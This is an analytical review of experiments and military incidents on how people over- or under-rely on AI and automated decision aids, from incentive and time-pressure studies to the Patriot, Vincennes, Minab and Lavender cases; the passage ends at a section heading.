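Suppose that a correct answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one pays nothing, and avoiding the effort is worth 1 penny. The effort is then worth about 17 percentage points of accuracy. A person who would be right 75 percent of the time should therefore accept advice from an AI that is right only 60 percent of the time, because the difference is only 15 points. The accuracy worth giving up to avoid the effort shrinks as the stakes rise, so the argument fits low-paid online work better than work in which an error could kill someone.

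Holstein and colleagues tested two alternatives to flat payment with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the task themselves. If they chose to solve it, they saw a screen with 16 possible categories and no longer saw the AI's answer. One group received a flat payment, another received a fixed bonus for solving any image correctly, and a third received a larger bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

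| | Flat payment | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accepting a correct AI answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Pay for solving an image correctly | 6p | 6p | 9p if the AI was unsure, otherwise 3p |
| AI answers accepted without trying to solve the image | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Same, on images where people outperform the AI | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Same, on images where the AI outperforms people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
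| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright. That drop overstates the change in reliance on the AI, because participants could choose to solve an image, enter the answer the AI had just given, and earn a bonus if it was right. People chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer at a rate of 45 percent with the fixed bonus, 32 percent with the targeted bonus and 17 percent with flat payment. Some of these matches were probably honest agreement, but several participants said they chose to solve images just to collect the bonus.

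This may also explain why, on images where the AI outperforms people, both bonus groups accepted its answer much less often than the flat payment group but were more accurate. Holstein and colleagues describe the lower acceptance as underreliance, but if people had been rejecting good advice, their accuracy should have fallen. Hiding the AI's answer until people had entered their own would have closed the loophole.

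The evidence that the targeted bonus improved decisions is weak. Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point gain in overall accuracy was highly significant, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference normally has to reach about 0.36 standard deviations to be significant at the 5 percent level. The gain on images where people outperform the AI was larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, but still below that threshold. The weighted analysis seems to have treated the data as much more precise than a sample of this size allows. The falls in outright acceptance, at 1.3 and 1.6 standard deviations, are large enough to be convincing.

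The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental effort. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes with the targeted bonus and 16.3 with flat payment. When time is limited, slower work can therefore outweigh a small gain in accuracy and lead to fewer correct decisions overall.

A targeted bonus also depends on the AI's confidence reliably indicating its accuracy, because the bonus gives people no extra reason to check an answer that is confident but wrong. Holstein and colleagues add that such bonuses are harder to use where staff have fixed salaries, where decisions are urgent, or where it takes a long time to learn whether a decision was right.

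### Accountability among pilots

Organisations can also give people a stronger personal reason to avoid errors by making them answer for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues tested this in the 1998 study of professional pilots that included the false engine fire. They told some of the pilots that the researchers would monitor and evaluate their use of the automated systems, then ask them to justify their performance in an interview.

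The researchers told the other pilots only that the study was about the pilot's role in automated cockpits. To make these pilots feel unobserved, the researchers said the data-collection computer had broken down. They also turned off the monitors at the observation station and pointed the video camera away.

The instructions had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who later said they had felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it, and made fewer omission errors. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu suggest that accountability works for professional pilots when they have internalised it, and that airlines should build a culture that supports this.

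The correlation does not establish that feeling accountable made the pilots check more. Careful pilots may both check their instruments and feel responsible for the result, even if neither causes the other. The pilots also answered the questionnaire after flying, so checking thoroughly may have led some to describe themselves as accountable. And the researchers looked for the relationship after the main comparison had found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely. The researchers controlled only the instructions, which made no detectable difference.

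That null result is not conclusive either. Airline pilots taking part in a NASA study may have felt accountable whatever the researchers told them, so the instructions may have had little effect. Nearly every pilot made the error on the engine fire, so the two groups could hardly have differed there. The result suggests only that telling professionals they will have to justify their decisions may add little if they already expect to.

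Imposed accountability did work with students in an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds than the others and checked the aid more often. They took no longer to respond, probably because checking required only a glance at the gauges. The researchers decided what each student was accountable for, so this is better evidence of cause than the pilots' questionnaire. An earlier abstract, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), described parallel experiments with students and pilots but reported only that participants who felt accountable did better.

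Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support, citing the 2023 hiring experiment, in which emphasising responsibility did not significantly increase checking. But their review covered only studies published since 2015, so it left out the experiment with students. The results may differ partly because a general reminder of responsibility gives people little reason to change a particular habit, whereas the students expected to answer for their accuracy. Cymek's partnered participants likewise kept checking when they expected feedback on their own performance.

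### Do long experiments create the problem?

In many experiments on AI advice, people make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row. Participants may get bored and start accepting whatever the AI suggests, so the experiments may exaggerate overreliance in jobs where people use an aid only occasionally. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this possibility with 47 people in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023).

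Participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with predictions from an AI that was wrong once in every five cases. Some did all 50 in one session, while the rest did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Some people in each group also saw explanations.

Over a single session, agreement with the AI's wrong predictions rose from about 47 to 60 percent, according to the fitted trend. People also put in less effort as the session went on, with the time spent on each biography falling from about 24 to 10 seconds. But average overreliance per participant did not differ significantly between this design and the one with short sessions, and one analysis found more overreliance in the short sessions.

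This is a weak test of short sessions because each of the four groups had only about a dozen people. Participants also complained about having so many sessions, so the design may have replaced one kind of tedium with another. Another possible explanation for the rise over time is that people come to trust an AI that is usually right, which would also happen at work.

The objection weakens estimates of how often people overrely. A rate averaged over 50 quick decisions may be too high for a doctor who consults an AI twice a day. The objection matters less for someone who reads mammograms or reviews online content for hours, since that work is also a long series of similar decisions.

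It also does not explain the whole problem. Agreement with wrong predictions was already near 47 percent at the start of the session, although some of those participants would have chosen the same wrong occupation without the aid. The professional pilots shut down a healthy engine in response to a single false warning during a realistic flight.

Comparisons between remedies are more robust because each group in an experiment usually completes the same number of tasks, so fatigue would raise errors in all groups without necessarily changing the differences between them. Fatigue could still affect how well a remedy works. A prompt that makes people think on the fifth decision may be a routine click by the fiftieth, so an average over a short experiment could overstate its benefit in a job where people see it every day.

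## Time pressure and military users: the experiments

Checking an aid's advice takes time, and many users have little of it. Researchers have studied how a short deadline affects people's reliance on aids when they solve puzzles, read medical images or match faces. A few have tested future officers and serving soldiers on military tasks.

### Why a deadline can favour the aid

An aid gives its answer immediately, but finding evidence against that answer takes longer because the person has to locate the raw information, read it and notice the conflict. If time runs out first, the person is left with the aid's answer. In a related effect that psychologists call anchoring, people start from the first answer they see. Adjusting away from it takes effort, and people stop sooner under time pressure.

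Relying more on software under a deadline can be sensible, though, and is not always overreliance. People working alone become less accurate when they hurry, but software usually does not.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested the effect of time pressure with 316 online participants, who had 20 minutes to treat as many imaginary sick aliens as they could. Participants chose each alien's medicine by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a valid but inferior one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one the other 20 percent. Some participants saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned red when it ran out, but people could keep working.

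| | Overreliance: no clocks | Overreliance: clocks | Accuracy: no clocks | Accuracy: clocks | Seconds per alien: no clocks | Seconds per alien: clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 |
| AI's advice first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first, then advice | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 |

Overreliance here means choosing the AI's medicine when it was inferior or wrong. An inferior medicine earns half a point for accuracy. The clocks significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first. These people averaged 41 seconds per alien, well under the 60 the clock allowed, so the clocks seem to have changed how they worked rather than made checking impossible.

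Even so, the aid was more useful under time pressure. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points among people without AI and by only 3 among people who saw its advice first. People who saw the advice first also scored about 1.1 points per minute, compared with 0.8 for those who answered before seeing it. But showing the advice first also led to the most overreliance, and an organisation that measured only output would choose this arrangement.

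An earlier experiment in the same paper had a less clear result. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks, and overreliance on advice shown first rose only from 51 percent without clocks to 56 percent with them, which was not statistically significant. People who had worked with the clocks kept up their faster pace after the clocks disappeared, which made the two kinds of block harder to compare. If the same happens at work, people who get used to deciding quickly may check less even when they have time.

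### Which answer comes first

Deadlines do not always make people follow an aid more. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw an AI's advice. Giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them follow the AI less.

These results are consistent with each other if people who run out of time keep whichever answer they already have. That answer is often the aid's when the advice comes first, but it is their own when they commit to a judgement before seeing the advice. In the second case, a short deadline may increase underreliance.

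*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* also found that the order matters. In its two experiments, an aid could reduce the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. In the alien experiment, however, advice shown first also protected accuracy, possibly because the AI gave an explanation that people could check against the rules on the screen.

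### Experts and face matching

Newer experiments have found that people rely on an aid more when they are hurried. The evidence is less clear on whether they also accept more of its errors.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

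The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Participants replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one that matched the AI's in 19 of 280 cases, or about 7 percent, both with and without the countdown. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from errors about 4 points smaller under the countdown to 21 points larger.

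The evidence for greater reliance is somewhat stronger. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its estimate, the average rose significantly from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. But this scale compares estimates made two weeks apart, and nobody repeated the task without AI. If hurried first estimates were less consistent, the score would rise even without an increase in the AI's influence. For the same reason, some of the 38 reversals might have happened without advice.

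The AI reduced the average error in participants' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But participants who switched to the AI's side of the 25 percent threshold, which determines treatment, gave up 38 correct answers and corrected only 29 wrong ones.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again, with no time limit on either answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

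Participants changed their answer in 17.7 percent of trials after a two-second view and 14.8 percent after a ten-second view. They had more reason to change after the shorter view, because their first answers were less accurate and disagreed with the system more often. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell from the first answer to the second by 44 percent of its starting value after two seconds and by 31 percent after ten. This difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

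The photographs disappeared before the system's answer was shown, so participants could not look again when the answer differed from their own. The experiment therefore tested how people weigh advice against a hurried impression, but could not test whether a deadline stops them from checking that advice.

Deadlines measured in hours can have similar effects. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 software developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers estimated that the tools saved 45 percent of the steps in the work for developers given one hour and 31 percent for those given four. These estimates measure reliance and are not direct evidence about errors, but developers who handed over more of the work generally understood the resulting program less well, which could make later mistakes harder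 for them to find.

Two older experiments used tasks closer to security and military work. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4 percent under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high pressure, mainly because hurried people missed more targets. Overall, people were slightly less accurate with the automated aid than without it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions and tightened the time limits towards the end. Participants then used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem, so people who use an aid more do not necessarily check it less.

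### Missed hazards and false alarms in drone control

The experiments above gave people advice on every case. A collision warning is silent most of the time, so its users have to decide how far to trust its silence as well as its alarms. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, studied both decisions with 68 people who monitored simulated drones. Some versions of the aid tended to miss hazards and others to give false alarms, but the researchers did not vary the time allowed.

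The paper distinguishes two ways of depending on an aid. Compliance means agreeing with the aid when it gives a warning, as when people leave a building because a smoke detector sounds. Reliance, which the paper uses more narrowly than is usual in this field, means agreeing with the aid when it is silent, as when people stay because the detector has not sounded.

People complied more with warnings from the aid that tended to miss hazards, and relied more on the silence of the aid that tended to give false alarms. Both responses make sense, because an aid that rarely gives false alarms is usually right when it warns, and one that warns too readily is usually right when it stays silent. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts, so a trust rating alone would not have shown the difference in behaviour.

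This leaves designers with a trade-off. An aid set to warn more readily will miss fewer hazards, but people will ignore more of its warnings, including true ones. If it warns less often, people will take each warning more seriously but must keep looking for hazards themselves, which is hard when they are busy. The imperfect aids in this experiment were right only 70 percent of the time. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, calls such error rates unrealistically high. People would probably take much longer to notice the failures of a more reliable aid.

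### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn combined time limits, advice and a military task in one experiment. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

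After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers introduced every adviser as a team member, but described some as extensively tested and trained and others as still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

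Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. To see who was most likely to do so, Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI products. Among people who received an AI's advice, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20 percent for those with the least background. It rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

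The curve measures reliance in general, not overreliance alone, because it counts changes in response to both right and wrong advice. People with the most AI background might have judged the advice better, or they might just have been more attached to their own answers. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased, which supports the first explanation.

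The fall at the top of the curve is also less certain than the size of the survey suggests, because three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. People who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, so the study cannot show that teaching someone about AI would make them rely on it more wisely.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds combined greater time pressure with better-hidden features, and every group made its identifications under a time limit.

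### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same experiment to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025, providing a rare direct measurement of overreliance among people in military training. The researchers invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

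The main analysis included only the AI advice given in the first five rounds, when participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it. In later rounds, one of the three identifying features could be completely hidden, so participants might have had no way to tell whether the AI was right.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
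| Adjusted rate among trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change answer after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The two pairs of rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of all the trials analysed, including those where the AI was right. About half of the trials had wrong advice, so the rates roughly double when only those trials count. The 18.2 and 8.3 percent come from a regression on 870 such trials from both groups, which adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. This second pair measures overreliance better because it leaves out trials where the AI could not mislead anyone.

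By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public), although the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors.

The adjusted rates still include trials where a person's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it, so the person had no correct answer to abandon. Cadets were right in 77 percent of practice rounds and the public in 52 percent. If their first answers in the timed rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice overturned roughly a tenth of the cadets' correct answers and a third of the public's. The difference in how easily the AI misled the two groups may therefore be larger than the difference in the published rates.

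The last row of the table needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues call this measure algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in some 45 percent of trials. But the denominator again includes the trials with wrong advice. Excluding those leaves about half of the trials, so people kept their answer in roughly 90 percent of the cases where the AI was right.

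That figure is too high to be a rate of rejection. The number of trials matches a count of every early round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Many people counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the correct answer and had no reason to change it. Cadets were probably right more often to begin with, so fewer of them had a mistake to correct. The similar percentages therefore do not show that the two groups were equally reluctant to accept correction.

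### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI make cadets better at judging when to follow it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and responsible use of AI. The explanation is plausible because training reduced commission errors among Skitka's students.

The regression gives less support to the idea that AI knowledge protected the cadets. Cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background (0.41 compared with 0.25), but background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. This measure therefore does not seem to capture what protected them. Attitudes to AI did not predict the errors either. This agrees with a simulator study by USAARL, a US Army research laboratory, which found that military aviators'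 self-reported trust is not enough to predict how much they use automation.

Cadets may also have been better at the task or tried harder. The regression adjusts for skill only coarsely, using a score on five practice rounds. West Point selects its students, and people who expect to command soldiers may take more care over identifying an enemy aircraft than members of an online panel. The cadets also came from one country's academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Chatbots came into wide use in the three years between the surveys, though Kahn and colleagues point out that the aircraft task had not changed. Randomly assigning cadets to take an AI course before or after the experiment would separate the effect of training from these differences.

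Cadets paid more attention than the public to what the researchers told them about an adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested, while the public's rates were nearly the same (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, so the exact rates are uncertain. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-founded confidence. Paying attention to testing records would be useful outside the experiment, but it could not improve anyone's accuracy here because the advice was right equally often under both descriptions.

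The advice was also right only about half the time, which is chance level for a choice between "friendly" and "enemy". Participants did not know this, but keeping their first answer was reasonable for anyone who could do better than chance. People tend to make more errors with an aid that is consistently accurate, so cadets might follow wrong advice more often from a good targeting system than they did here. Answering first may also have protected them, because they already had an answer of their own when time ran short, while an operator who sees the AI's recommendation first does not.

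The experiment also did not test teaming, because it described every adviser as a "team member" and had no comparison group to show whether that description made people more or less careful. It did not measure omission errors either, because participants gave only one answer in rounds without advice.

### Soldiers who distrust the aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger military study, used a close replica of an AI system that helps select military targets. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. The researchers contrast this with widespread fears of automation bias.

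The result weakens the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But people can reject an aid's advice too often overall and still accept some of its worst errors, as they did in several experiments with civilians. Reluctance to approve a strike that could kill many bystanders may also reflect a judgement about acceptable harm rather than about the AI's accuracy. Adding explanations reduced the aversion in the study. In a targeting system, that is an improvement only if soldiers accept more correct recommendations without also accepting more wrong ones.

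## Overreliance in military operations: the record

After a real operation, investigators have to reconstruct when the aid was wrong and what each person could see, both of which researchers know in an experiment. Much of the evidence may be secret or come from anonymous sources. Some accidents involving automated military systems closely fit the definition of overreliance. In others, people disregarded a system that was right, or the system used data that was already wrong.

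### Patriot units in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, an American fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, so the incident provides no evidence about how Patriot crews used their system. In the other two, the system misclassified coalition aircraft and Patriot units shot them down, killing three people.

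Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared Patriot with Aegis, a similar system on Navy ships. Both can run in several modes. In the most manual mode, an operator identifies each object on the radar from its speed, position and signals. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks the threats and the operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

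In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a target the system had misidentified. A British inquiry into the loss of a Tornado jet found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide.

Kahn and colleagues trace the errors partly to Army policy. Guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged operators to trust it. Overreliance was therefore a likely cause, but not the only one. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures and judged that Patriot's displays and software did not suit the mission. An operator with one minute to decide can hardly question a classification if nothing on the display suggests it is wrong.

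The operators also had a reason to trust the system, because wrongly rejecting a missile warning could lead to deaths on the ground. How much trust was justified depended on how many of the warnings were true. Coalition aircraft greatly outnumbered Iraqi missiles in 2003, so even a low rate of misclassifying aircraft as missiles could have made a large share of the warnings false.

### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

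The Navy gave people a larger role. Several trained sailors work on identifying each Aegis radar contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment used to request an aircraft's identity might malfunction, and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, it told them to assume the contact was an enemy.

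In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The missiles hit about seven minutes after the airliner took off. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

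This was the opposite of the Patriot error, since following the system would have saved the airliner. But the crew may not have distrusted Aegis. They seem not to have recognised what it showed, which suggests that expecting an attack led them to misread the data. Professional pilots in the NASA simulator likewise remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. Training the crew to be more suspicious of Aegis would not have corrected this error, and might have made it more likely.

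The two systems' records cannot show which service had the better policy. Nobody has published how many correct and incorrect identifications each system made, and the accidents happened in different wars and against different threats. The Navy's manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so it may reflect lessons from the accident rather than what the crew had been taught beforehand.

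### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US-Iran war, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated in the US military. It described the ship's cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to help write up this conclusion in the military's usual format for such reports. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board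 when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found the error and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

The analyst's mistake is the clearest example of apparent overreliance among the 2026 cases. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls it an apparent textbook example of automation bias. Strictly, a commission error also requires that other available information contradicted the advice. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and did not establish what the analyst could see. But officials later found the error by reviewing the intelligence, so the analyst could probably have found it too.

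According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the commanders treated the report as accurate, and it was formatted like any other. If they did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, they had no reason to apply any training about AI errors. Their approval was not an independent check either, because they were judging the chatbot's conclusion in the analyst's report. The later review worked because it returned to the original evidence, and there was time for it because a cargo ship's voyage takes hours or days.

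Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and other coverage, such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeats it without independent confirmation. The sources also said similar errors had happened before. Schuler adds that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

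### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead, many of them children. In March, The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the strike as saying the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was at fault and that outdated data might be the reason. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015.

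Early suspicion fell on the Maven Smart System, a planning platform made by the software company Palantir. The US version runs partly on Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But the United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post they would be surprised if the site was not already on a list.

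In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources, including former military officials, who blame the strike on the people who analysed satellite images and maintained the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

People had many chances to catch the error. Officials responsible for the database entry had about ten years to update it. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but the military's systems did not share information and the note went unseen. Legal advisers review targets, and a senior commander has to approve them. Albergotti reports that reviewers also normally recheck each target in the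 last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison here.

Reporting in July pointed to a different failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify the old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency". Common Dreams adds that the warnings went to senior military officials, who put the targets on the strike list anyway.

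If this is right, the software gave correct warnings and officials did not act on them. That looks more like underreliance than overreliance, but neither term fits well, because the officials may have believed the warnings and accepted the risk. In that case, teaching them to judge the software's reliability would not have changed their decision.

Overreliance could still have contributed. Precise coordinates and a priority ranking might make an old database entry look recently confirmed, much as the standard format made the report on the Chinese ship look like ordinary intelligence. No published evidence shows this happened. Some coverage of the strike also cites Maven's accuracy at identifying objects, which Air Force Times gives as about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024 and have little bearing on Minab, where the error was probably an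 outdated record of what a building was used for.

The pace of the campaign probably mattered more. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites White House figures of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again because of this speed and scale.

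The shortage of time was different from the one that Patriot crews faced. Those crews had to respond to an incoming missile before it hit, but the United States chose when to start this war and how many fixed targets to strike on the first day. If comparing a target's file with recent images took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or two eight-hour days for about 31 people. The real work may be slower, and the analysts had many other targets to check. Still, for fixed targets chosen in advance, the time available to check each one depends largely on how many analysts are assigned and how many targets commanders want.

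Palantir has since made upgrades to Maven that are meant to make it recheck its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target, according to Keating's summary of a September Bloomberg report. This could catch outdated entries, but only if the system can access the information that contradicts them. Rechecking the same database would not have found the analyst's 2019 note. The change also does not address the failure that CNN's sources described, unless commanders can no longer bypass the result.

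### Lavender

In 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that intelligence personnel then approved them as bombing targets. Keating cites the magazine's finding that the personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" early in the war, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. One officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

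The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts examined each target independently.

If the officer's description is accurate, the check could catch only one kind of error, in which the system had mistaken a woman for a male militant. Even if the officer performed it perfectly, the check would not reveal that a man had no connection to Hamas.

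Calling this overreliance may also misplace the responsibility. When a system scores people by how closely they resemble known militants, commanders decide how high a score makes someone a target. A lower threshold produces more targets and usually a larger share of errors, and an officer with 20 seconds per name cannot compensate for that. Another officer told +972 that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

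At an error rate of 10 percent, a list of 37,000 people would contain 3,700 mistakes. If commanders knew the rate and used the list anyway, they had decided how many errors to accept and were not overestimating the system's accuracy. Automation bias better describes an officer who believed each recommendation was sound, and the published accounts do not make clear how many did.

### Approval and control

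In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. But witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

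Cooper and the witnesses could both be right, because a person can make every final decision without improving any of them. Human approval works as a check on errors only if reviewers are less likely to approve a wrong recommendation than a right one. A reviewer who approves 99 percent of both reduces the number of strikes by 1 percent but does not make the remaining strikes more accurate. Measuring human control therefore requires knowing how reviewers respond to wrong recommendations, as does measuring overreliance in an experiment.

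The Patriot shootdowns support the witnesses' concern. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system is in practice fully automatic if its staff lack adequate training. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the newer targeting systems make the problem harder. Automated air defences work within narrow limits that people set in advance, whereas systems such as Maven help people judge what to attack. Militaries built their oversight for decisions that people made at human speed.

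Summers also points out that lawfulness is only part of that judgement. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still turn an ally or local community against the military that carried it out. A reviewer who has time only to confirm the target's identity cannot weigh those consequences.

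### What individual cases can show

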